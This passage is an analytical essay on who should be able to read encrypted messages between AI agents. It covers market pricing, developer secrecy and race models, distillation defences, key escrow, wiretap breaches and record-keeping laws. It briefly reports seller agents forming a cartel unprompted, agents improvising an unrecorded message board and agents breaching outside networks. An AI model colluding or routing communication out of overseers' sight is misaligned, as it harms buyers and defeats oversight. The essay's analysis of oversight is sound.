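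Giving the principals audit copies wouldn't be enough here. In OpenAI's case, a readable copy would help the customer, the person shut out. But a seller whose agent joins a cartel may be happy to keep the record to itself, especially after demanding higher margins. An honest company could still use its copy to find out what its agent had agreed to, which could happen without its instruction, since the sellers in the auction began to coordinate although nobody had told them to. But buyers would be protected only if someone independent of the sellers could also access the record.

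### Protecting a buyer's limit from a platform

Encryption can just as well shift bargaining power towards the weaker side. Suppose a shop can supply an item for €100, and its customers' limits are spread evenly between €100 and €200. Each customer's agent stores its limit in messages that pass through a shopping platform. If the platform can't read them, the shop has to set one price for everyone. At a price $p$, the share of customers who buy is $(200-p)/100$, so the shop's average profit per customer is

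$$(p-100)\,\frac{200-p}{100},$$

which is highest at $p = 150$. If the platform reads the limits and passes them on, the shop can charge each customer almost exactly the most that customer will pay.

| | Platform can't read the limits | Platform passes them to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €150 for everyone | Each customer's limit |
| Customers who buy | Half | All |
| Average gain per customer | €12.50 | Almost €0 |
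| Shop's average profit per customer | €25 | Almost €50 |
| Total | €37.50 | Almost €50 |

The total is larger when the platform reads the messages, because the shop can also sell to people who would pay only €120. But the shop, or the platform if it charges for the information, takes almost all of it. Encryption lowers the shop's profit, but the shop isn't entitled to know its customers' limits, so this loss doesn't count against the proposition.

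Some customers could still be worse off with encryption. A customer who can afford only €120 won't buy an item at €150, but the shop might offer it for €115 if it knew their limit. With end-to-end encryption under the customer's own key, the customer's agent can choose to reveal the limit in return for a discount. If the platform holds the key instead, it decides whether to reveal the limit. A marketplace could truthfully advertise encrypted messages and still read every customer's limit, which would be especially tempting if it also sold its own goods.

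Even with the right key, the protection depends on what the customer's agent tells the seller. Zhu and colleagues instructed their buyers' agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many revealed them as soon as the seller asked. The seller's agent then based its offers on the budget, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. Encryption can't prevent this, nor can it hide a limit that the other side works out from a midpoint price.

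A large budget by itself also made the agents less careful. With budgets at or above the retail price, buyers' agents tended to accept the first offer they could afford. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the least favourable budget than at the most favourable one. A customer could avoid both problems by giving the agent a limit well below what they can really pay, and raising it only if no seller accepts. This takes some time and may mean missing a few deals, but it works no matter who can read the messages.

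## Rival AI developers: secrecy, racing and confidential channels between competitors

A company might hide its agents' messages because it is cheating its customers, but an honest company may also hide them if it fears falling behind rivals that do. Competition could therefore make unreadable agent traffic normal even if most AI developers would prefer openness.

### A game of hiding

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to let customers read the messages between the developer's own agents. Readable messages make agents easier to trust and correct, which is good for business. But a rival can sign up as a customer and learn from the messages. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative.

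| | B readable | B hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A readable | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A hidden | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stays readable, A gets 4 by hiding and 3 by staying readable. If B hides, A gets 2 by hiding and 1 by staying readable. A does better by hiding in either case, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both hide and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if neither hid.

Now suppose customers or regulators impose a cost of 2 on any developer that hides its agents' messages.

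| | B readable | B hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A readable | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A hidden | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each developer now does better by staying readable, whatever the other does. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect, because hiding gains a developer exactly 1 whether or not the other hides. But if a developer expects to get away with hiding more than half the time, a penalty of 2 averages less than 1, so it will hide again. Customers can easily spot ciphertext in a log, but they are less likely to notice messages that never leave the developer's servers.

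The real payoffs may also make it a different game. If hiding while the rival is readable gives only 2.5 instead of 4, a developer prefers to do whatever its rival does. It will stay readable if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If hiding instead mainly keeps out companies that copy both developers, both may do best when both hide, and only their customers lose.

| Game | What we would expect to see | What would keep messages readable |
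|---|---|---|
| Each gains by hiding, but both prefer openness | Developers hide even from open rivals, but would welcome a rule that binds everyone | A cost on hiding, or an enforceable rule |
| Each wants to match its rival | Developers hide only after a rival does, or when they expect it to | Good evidence that rivals will stay open |
| Both prefer hiding | Developers help each other hide and oppose rules that require openness | A higher cost, or another defence against copying |

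To tell these games apart, we would need to know how much business a developer loses by hiding, and whether copiers start copying a developer that stays readable when its rivals hide.

Pressure from users has already led one developer to promise more openness about its safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards could change an answer without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) criticised this the next day. Within days, Anthropic apologised and promised to show users when it passed a suspected distillation request to an older model, according to WinBuzzer (2026). But Anthropic changed only how it tells users about safeguards, and it still encrypts its models' reasoning.

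### Distillation and what laboratories now withhold

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can be very effective. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, a 2019 model that was 40% smaller than Google's BERT but reached 97% of its performance. Developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and in 2024 OpenAI encouraged customers to distil its models through its own service. Developers object when rivals distil their models without permission.

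In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek that month in a letter to a US congressional committee. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million conversations through 25,000 accounts.

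Some campaigns target the models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes 16,000 extraction requests in July from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI says people associated with Moonshot were at the core of this campaign, but it doesn't know whether all the operators worked together or how much they obtained. In July, Moonshot denied that it had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

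These figures come from the companies making the accusations, and outsiders can't easily check them. China has rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article also points out that American developers want to protect their business model from cheap Chinese alternatives. Computer Weekly adds that many people accuse the same developers of training on other people's data without permission.

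OpenAI and Anthropic both withhold their models' exact reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, users normally see final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's interactions with tools. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that customers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks and send them back with the next request so that Claude has the full context. Customers store these blocks but can't read them, as with OpenAI's encrypted messages between Codex agents. Techzine reports that Google no longer fully discloses its models' reasoning either.

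Both companies have also restricted how customers can reuse the blocks. With the newest Claude models, an encrypted block works only with the unchanged conversation that produced it. For some older models, this restriction applies only to accounts created since 31 August. Several models ignore blocks from an unconnected account. OpenAI has similar limits on GPT-6.2, and less protected older models can't read GPT-6.2's reasoning.

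Anthropic says encryption also protects customers, because a leaked transcript doesn't reveal private information in the reasoning. But this protection doesn't require hiding the reasoning from the customers themselves. The restrictions also inconvenience honest customers, because software that shortens or edits earlier parts of a conversation may stop working until its developers adapt it.

The defences seem to work well by the companies' own measurements. In The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic claims that distillers now extract 90% to 99% less reasoning than before. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither result shows how much the defences slow down rivals, who can still train on final answers.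 Some rivals also buy logs of other people's conversations.

OpenAI has tested how much seeing a model's exact reasoning helps in copying it. It trained one student model on a stronger model's exact reasoning, and another on what users normally see, including summaries. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the first student usually did better after initial training. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested, and the second student did better when they had less. OpenAI still concludes that hiding reasoning can limit the spread of dangerous hacking skills, which copies might offer without the original's safeguards.

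The mixed result suggests that developers could give customers readable summaries of agents' messages and still keep some of their protection. They might even gain little by withholding the full text. A customer would learn more from a summary than from ciphertext, but the summary could leave out the words that caused an accident.

Distillation also helps show which game the developers are playing. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes American rivals working together against distillation, and OpenAI says it shares signs of attacks with other developers. They would have little reason to help each other if each mainly wanted to gain an advantage by hiding. This best fits the third game, in which both developers prefer hiding. If so, a rule binding them all equally would not be enough to win their support for openness. However, if a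 copier blocked by one developer moves on to the next, each also has a reason to hide before the others do. The developers could find out whether this happens by pooling their records of where blocked copiers went.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Competition could also make developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $x$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $x - s$, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

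A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e=1$, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is large, teams tend to differ more in capability, and cutting safety makes less difference to who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows the capability of all the teams.

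The third situation is the easiest to work through. Suppose team A leads team B by 0.3 and the enmity is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, B can overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.2. This gives B almost a 20% chance of success, which is better than the nothing it gets if A wins. To stay ahead, A has to lower its own safety until B no longer gains by overtaking. In general, if A leads by $\Delta$, B gets $s-\Delta$ by just overtaking and $(1-e)s$ by letting A win. These are equal when

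$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

With a lead of 0.3, A's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With a lead of 1 or more, A can take every precaution.

When teams know only their own capability, a strong team expects to win and can afford to be careful, while a weak team takes more risks. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the safety level is $x/2$, up to a maximum of 1. When teams know nothing, they all choose the same level, $\mu/(en)$, again up to a maximum of 1. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

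| Enmity $e$ | Range of capability $\mu$ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In the third row, the risk is almost three times as high when teams know each other's capabilities as when each knows only its own. Two strong teams that know they are close will both cut safety. If they don't know, both are careful, and a risky team wins only when both are weak. With five teams instead of two, the figures in this row rise to 20%, 33% and 45%.

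According to the paper's abstract, danger increases as teams learn more about themselves and each other. The fourth row is an exception, stated later in the paper, in which public knowledge is safer than private knowledge because there is less enmity and the range of capabilities is narrow.

The safest situation, in which developers don't know even their own capability, is also the least realistic today. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could argue that researchers were effectively in that position, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their models constantly, so they know their own results even when encryption hides them from rivals. The useful comparison is therefore between the last two columns.

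### When knowing one's position calms a race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change one assumption. In the earlier model, the highest score always wins. In theirs, two states compete and luck plays a part. If their scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first state wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}.$$

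In this formula, $e$ is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. The number $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning if $m$ is 1 and a 77% chance if $m$ is 6, and it is almost certain to win if $m$ is 50.

Public information has two opposing effects in this model. States that discover they are close still cut safety to get ahead. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because both know the one behind is unlikely to win. When $m$ is small, even close rivals gain little by cutting safety, so the second effect is stronger.

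In the paper's main example, enmity is 0.9 and capability ranges from 0 to 1.44. Public information is safer than private information when $m$ is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. With these values, the extra danger disappears when luck plays no part, and the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% whether information is public or private.

The two papers therefore conflict less than their main results suggest. As $m$ grows without limit, the newer model gives the same strategies under public information as the older one. Their results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about whether a small lead guarantees victory. Enmity and the range of capabilities also matter, as the table for the older model shows. Applying the models to AI requires estimating whether a developer a few months ahead would take the whole prize or just sell more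 for a while. If rivals can quickly catch up and share the market, a lead isn't very decisive, and openness about capability should make the race safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with cases from the Cold War:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | Lower risk: South Africa's secret nuclear programme | Higher risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
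| Capabilities public | Higher risk: the space race | Lower risk: states that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

In the missile race, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. In 1961, it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union only four. Knowing this earlier might have calmed the race, but information can come too late to stop a programme that is already funded and under way. The United States kept building after it learned the truth, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

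The space race suggests the opposite effect. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then sped it up, and the first American satellite followed four months later. Many other things were going on in both cases, so they illustrate the model without really testing it.

Research is also divided on how states and teams behave when they are behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another theoretical model, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing one isn't very capable, the trailing rival doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind made development less safe, which is a reason to doubt that a developer will calmly accept being second.

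### What encryption would hide in an AI race

These models of racing concern what developers know about each other's capabilities, and agents' messages are a minor source of that knowledge. Developers sell their AI systems and publish test results, so rivals have a fair idea of who is ahead without reading any agent's instructions. Secrecy about unreleased systems would affect what rivals know more than encrypting agents' messages would.

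Hiding reasoning and agents' messages affects a race mainly by making the leader harder to copy. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with full information and an enmity of 1, a leader that increases its lead from 0.1 to 0.5 can raise its safety level by the same amount. This is the best argument that hiding methods makes a race safer. It assumes the leader uses the extra time for precautions, but a real company may not do so if it can earn more by releasing its next model sooner.

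It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine what happens when the loser's precautions matter too. In that case, with no information about capabilities, both sides put less into safety because neither gets the full benefit of its own precautions. AI races are probably more like this, since a developer can cause serious harm with a model it is still testing, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

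Knowing what rivals are doing may be more useful than knowing how capable they are. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that develop a dangerous technology until they decide to stop. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If the firms can't easily tell whether a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each waits for the others to give up first.

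Suppose two developers agree to pause a dangerous kind of training. Each could let an inspector read its agents' task logs to confirm that no such training is under way. The inspector wouldn't need to publish the logs or show them to the other developer. If only a developer can decrypt its own logs, the inspector has to take the developer's word. An encrypted channel to the inspector could protect the developer's methods and reassure its rival.

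### The Moscow–Washington hotline

For decades, governments have used encryption to communicate with rivals. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments signed an agreement in Geneva to set up a direct link, which opened that August. It carried encrypted messages between teleprinters, machines that send and print text.

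The link encrypted messages with one-time tapes. Each tape carried a long series of random bits $k$, and the sender's machine combined them with the bits of the message $m$:

$$c_i = m_i \oplus k_i.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. For example, a message of 10110 and a key of 01101 give the ciphertext 11011. Combining the ciphertext with the same key recovers the message. If the key is truly random, secret, at least as long as the message and never reused, an eavesdropper learns nothing about the message except its length, even with unlimited computing power.

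Moscow and Washington each made the tapes for encrypting the messages it would send, and delivered copies for decrypting them through its embassy in the other capital. A carelessly made tape would put only its maker's messages at risk, so neither side had to trust the other to protect its messages. The method was also well known, so neither side had to reveal the cipher machines it used for its own secrets.

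The hotline is a good example of encryption that helps both rivals. Both sides could read everything, and no vendor or other third party held a key. People elsewhere couldn't read the messages, but they benefited if the hotline made nuclear war less likely. Plaintext would have been worse for almost everyone, because leaders might have been less frank and other governments could have read the messages.

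A modern version should also authenticate each message, especially if a false alarm could start a conflict. With one-time tapes alone, an attacker who correctly guesses part of a message can alter that part by changing the matching bits of the ciphertext, without knowing the key.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel between the United States and China for AI incidents. It also announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, which Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) describes as a separate part of the announcement. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site, noted that the announcement didn't specify a start date, the incidents the channel would cover or the information each side would share.

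On 11 November, shortly before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) still described the channel as a plan. After that meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement. News reports up to late November do not say that the incident channel has opened.

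Encrypting an AI incident channel between the US and China would be easier than setting up the reporting it depends on. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. He suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could trigger a notice. Another expert, Kyle Chan, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

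Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how it protects sensitive information. Encryption can keep that information from outsiders, but each government worries mainly about what the other will learn. Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. The United States could send the hospital's address, the time of the break-in and the passwords the agent stole. These details would help China stop the damage and reveal fairly little about the model. A full transcript would help investigators more, but it might also show a rival how the agent broke in.

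The two governments could agree in advance on a short first notice that contains only what the victim needs to stop the harm, and decide later what else to share. A signature on the notice would show who sent it. But each side would still have to judge whether the other was telling the truth, because a government may find it convenient to call a deliberate attack an accident.

A channel between two governments also leaves out other countries that an incident may affect. According to VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals. A notice about such a breach would not help Australian patients if it went only to Beijing, because their government would need to be warned too.

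## Required access: spare keys for the state and message records in finance

Governments have long wanted to read other people's encrypted messages when a court allows it. In the 1990s, the United States tried to do this through key escrow, in which a third party holds a spare key. US financial regulators instead let brokers encrypt their messages but require them to keep readable copies. Both approaches are older than AI agents, but either might give outsiders with a legitimate need access to what agents write.

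### The Clipper chip

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recounts that the US government feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded AT&T to switch to a new chip called Clipper. Clipper offered strong encryption, but the government would hold a spare key to every chip.

The government split each spare key between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the other was a division of the Treasury. According to Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today* (1994), the system worked as follows:

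1. Officials generate a secret key $K$ for each chip and a random number $K_1$ of the same length. They calculate $K_2 = K \oplus K_1$, then give $K_1$ to one agency and $K_2$ to the other.
2. When two people make an encrypted call, their devices agree on a fresh session key. Each chip encrypts the session key under its own $K$ and sends the result with its serial number. A further key, the same for all chips, encrypts this whole package.
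3. Investigators with a court order intercept the call and use the common key to read the serial number.
4. They certify to both agencies that the wiretap is lawful, and a government lawyer confirms it. Each agency releases its part of the key.
5. A special computer calculates $K = K_1 \oplus K_2$, decrypts the session key, and then decrypts the call.
6. Investigators erase $K$ by the end of the authorised wiretap and confirm this to both agencies.

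The symbol $\oplus$ denotes the operation the hotline used to combine messages with its tapes. Because $K_1$ is random, someone who has only one part learns nothing about $K$.

To protect the keys, officers from both agencies watched the chips being programmed, kept the key parts in safes that took two people to open, and carried them to investigators by hand. A planned automated version of the system would let investigators start decrypting within two hours of certifying a wiretap. Smid managed the programme and Denning had reviewed it, but they state that they do not assess how effective the safeguards were.

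The government made Clipper a voluntary standard in February 1994. AT&T was the only company to build a full product with it, and the device cost more than \$1,000 while software could increasingly encrypt for almost nothing. That year Blaze, who worked in AT&T's research division, showed that users could keep the strong encryption while blocking the government's access. Criminals could also use other encryption. The government's main leverage was its control over exports of encryption products, and it gave up on escrow when it relaxed those controls around 2000.

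Blaze thinks escrow would have failed even without the flaw he found, partly because a growing database of everyone's keys would have been an attractive target. Others worried about the government itself. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes the cryptographer Phil Zimmermann, who told the US Senate in 1996 that bad people sometimes win elections. He warned that, with the wrong technology in place, a government run by such people could watch all its opponents and might be "the last government we ever elect". Splitting the keys between two agencies offers little protection against this, because both answer to the same government.

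### Why spare keys weaken everyone's encryption

After British and American leaders again called for access to encrypted messages, fifteen security experts assessed the idea in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They argue that nobody knows how to build access for the state without giving criminals and foreign spies new ways in, though they don't object to lawful surveillance.

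Spare keys conflict with forward secrecy, which relies on destroying old keys. A spare key must be kept so that it can open old messages, and anyone who steals it can decrypt everything that depended on it.

A spare key may also let its holder forge messages. Modern systems often use the same temporary key to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. A third party with that key can write a message that seems to come from the original sender. Forgery could be especially harmful between AI agents, because an agent may act on a false payment order before any person sees it. A separate digital signature would prevent such forgery, provided the signing key stays with the sender. Abelson and colleagues warn that separating the two functions takes more computing and leaves more room for mistakes.

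The holder of the spare keys becomes a target too. Engineers would normally protect such valuable keys by storing them offline or dividing them among several people, but both precautions are impractical when police want access quickly. The Clipper agencies divided their keys, but their method relied on officers carrying disks by hand, which could not serve thousands of police forces investigating messages on many apps.

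It is also unclear which governments should hold keys. If an American company's agent negotiates with a Chinese supplier's agent, both governments may demand access. Either company could reasonably refuse to use a system that lets the other's government read its offers.

Abelson and colleagues support their argument with failures in systems that gave governments direct access to plaintext. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers used the wiretapping function of a Vodafone telephone switch in Greece to eavesdrop on 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister. When the US National Security Agency tested switches built for lawful wiretapping, it found security problems in every one that manufacturers submitted.

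### The Salt Typhoon intrusions

A larger case came to light in October 2024. A US law called CALEA requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police can carry out lawful wiretaps. According to press reports summarised in The Record's *US agencies confirm Beijing-linked telecom breach involving call records of politicians, wiretaps*, a Chinese government group called Salt Typhoon broke into AT&T, Verizon and Lumen and targeted their wiretap systems.

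In a joint statement that November, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, confirmed that hackers linked to China had stolen customers' call records. The hackers had also accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reported that the hacking affected about 80 companies in the United States and abroad.

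The intrusions are good evidence that spies want access to wiretap systems, which can show them whom the police are watching, but weaker evidence that the spies got in through them. A senior FBI official told Nextgov that the wiretap systems were one of several targets and not necessarily the first point of entry. At two of the companies, the hackers had explored other parts of the network before they reached the wiretap system. They might therefore have stolen many of the call records even without CALEA.

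A telephone company can already listen to ordinary calls on its network, so no spare keys were involved. A stolen spare key could do more damage, because it would open messages that the company carrying them can't read.

Moving the keys from companies to the government wouldn't remove the risk either. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026) reports that somebody broke into the network the FBI uses to manage wiretaps, which contained data from electronic surveillance and personal details of people under investigation.

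### What law enforcement replies

Abelson and colleagues quote James Comey, then director of the FBI, as asking for a "front door", with clear rules and court orders. He rejected the term "back door". He argued that companies can deal with the security risks better if they plan for lawful access when they design a product than if they have to improvise when the police arrive. Denning and Smid had made the basic case for access two decades earlier, writing that wiretaps had been essential for solving serious crimes, including terrorism and organised crime.

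The case that encrypted communication benefits everyone has to account for fraud victims. They have a strong claim to a proper investigation, and they are worse off if encryption hides the one message that would have convicted the fraudster. The same could happen if the fraudster used AI agents.

It's less clear how often encryption has this effect. Observador's *Comissão Europeia propõe roteiro para acesso de dados digitais de criminalidade* (2025) repeats the European Commission's figure that 85% of criminal investigations rely on electronic evidence, but that includes evidence the police can read. In 1992, the FBI warned that within three years it might understand no more than 40% of its wiretaps, which didn't happen. Blaze reports that in 2010, American investigators met encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never kept them from the evidence. However, many more people have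 begun to use end-to-end encryption since then.

Blaze's explanation for the low number may remain true even if the number changes. Investigators who can't decrypt a message on the network can often find its plaintext, or the key, on a computer at one end. AI agents usually leave more plaintext than phone calls do, and with a court order, investigators can ask an agent's operator for any transcripts. This works less well against a criminal who runs an open model on a private computer and keeps no logs, but that criminal could also avoid an escrow system.

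### European proposals in late 2026

Two European plans have revived this dispute. One is a proposed law against child sexual abuse, which critics call "Chat Control". According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the Commission's 2022 draft would have let authorities order messaging services, including end-to-end encrypted ones, to scan what people send. The European Parliament excluded encrypted services from such orders in its 2023 position. In October 2025, Denmark, which was chairing the Council of member states' governments, proposed removing compulsory scanning altogether.

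Providers may still choose to scan messages that aren't end-to-end encrypted. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that an interim law from July allows this until 3 April 2028. Negotiators are working on permanent rules, but a sixth round of talks ended in September without agreement on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). By late November, negotiators had provisionally left end-to-end encrypted content out of the law.

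*Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* reports that a leaked proposal from Ireland, which now chairs the Council, would remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the sender's device before encrypting it. More than 600 researchers wrote to the negotiators to object to the plans. The next round of talks was due on 8 December.

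Client-side scanning needs no spare key because it reads plaintext at an endpoint, as Muse did with Signal messages. The draft law covers services for communication between people, so it may not apply to a channel that only agents use, but it would probably affect an agent that takes part in a person's chat.

The other plan is the Commission's 2025 roadmap for police access to data, which lists decryption among its six areas of work. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, argues that investigators are losing ground to criminals because they can't access data. The Dutch justice minister, Van Weel, says in Security.NL's *Minister* (2026) that the Commission's decryption plans concern phones police have already seized and don't call for breaking chat encryption. The Commission is also studying whether targeted access to encrypted information is feasible. The Dutch government opposes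 any system that would weaken encryption for all of a service's users.

### What brokers must keep

US securities regulators need to know what brokers told their clients and each other, but they don't hold keys to brokers' messages. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), Rule 17a-4(b)(4) of the Securities Exchange Act requires brokers to keep the originals of communications they receive and copies of those they send, in an easily accessible form. The rule covers communications about the broker's business, including messages within the firm. Investment advisers have a narrower duty, which covers four categories of records, according to Carlton Fields, another law firm.

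A broker can meet the rule and still encrypt its messages so that outsiders can't read them. Its own software decrypts each message at the endpoint and saves a copy in the firm's archive. If the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigates, it asks the firm for the relevant records.

Many employees avoided the archive by discussing business in texts and instant messages on their personal phones. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, began investigating this in 2021. By December 2024, Holland & Knight had counted more than 100 firms and other entities. According to Compliance Week, the two agencies together imposed nearly \$3.6 billion in penalties.

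One group of 16 firms paid \$81 million, or about \$5 million each. Akin Gump's *SEC Fines 16 Firms More Than \$81 Million for Off-Channel Communications* reports that these firms admitted their failures and agreed to pay independent consultants to review their procedures. The SEC said the missing records had probably deprived it of evidence in several investigations, and that employees at various levels had broken the rules.

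Briz and Kernisky (2025) wrote in March 2025, in *The Off-Channel Communications Sweep May Be Going Offline*, that the wave of penalties appeared to be coming to an end. Even if enforcement eases, brokers still have to keep the records.

### Why a broker's archive isn't key escrow

The essential difference is that the supervised firm holds the copy.

| | Clipper's key escrow | A broker's archive |
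|---|---|---|
| Who can open the messages? | The two government agencies' key parts, combined | The firm |
| Whom does it cover? | Anyone who uses the chip | Firms in a regulated business |
| How does the state get access? | It intercepts a call and obtains the key without telling the callers | It asks the firm, which therefore knows |
| What could a thief who steals the keys read? | Any call the thief intercepts on any chip in the database | The records of one firm |
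| How can someone avoid it? | By using other encryption | By using an unrecorded channel |

The firm can also keep using forward secrecy on the network, because its software can save each message before destroying the temporary key. The saved copies need protection too. If the firm encrypts its whole archive under one key, a thief who gets that key and the archive can read years of messages, which is the danger Abelson and colleagues describe. The firm can reduce the damage by using a new archive key each month and deleting records it no longer has to keep.

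Many companies already keep spare keys to their employees' devices, but this arrangement is much harder to extend to the whole world. A company knows its own staff and can decide who may open a laptop. A service that held everyone's spare keys would have to judge requests from thousands of police forces about people it knows nothing about.

A dishonest firm may delete the message records it keeps. Signed copies held by its clients or trading partners could expose the deletion. But when both sides want to hide an agreement, a regulator may have to rely on penalties for missing records. These penalties work only if someone notices that the records are missing and the penalty exceeds what the firm gains by hiding them.

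A similar rule for sellers' agents would help buyers in markets like the simulated auction. Each seller would keep its agent's messages, and a competition authority that noticed unusual prices could demand them. The authority wouldn't need its own key, and honest sellers' plans would stay hidden from their rivals.

Such a rule may be easier to enforce for agents than for people. An employer can't see everything an employee types on a personal phone, but it can run its agent on a machine that allows only recorded channels. This might not work, as OpenAI's agents showed when they improvised a message board. A broker would also have to check its vendor's design, because it can't keep readable copies of messages that only the vendor can decrypt. Remizov's proposed audit copy would close that gap. The rule was written with people in mind, so it isn't clear whether an instruction from one of a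 broker's agents to another counts as a business communication.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks, events that help the provider monitor the system after sale, and events that help the organisation using it check how it operates. High-risk systems include those used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

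Providers and the organisations that use their systems must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Authorities can ask a provider for access, but as with brokers, the companies keep the records and the state receives no spare key.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

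The logging articles don't mention messages between agents, so whether they cover a message depends on what the message does. Suppose an employer uses several agents to screen job applicants, and the main agent tells a subagent to mark down anyone with a career gap. Selecting applicants is a high-risk use, and this instruction could explain why the system rejects many parents who took time off, so it's reasonable to think the log should record it.

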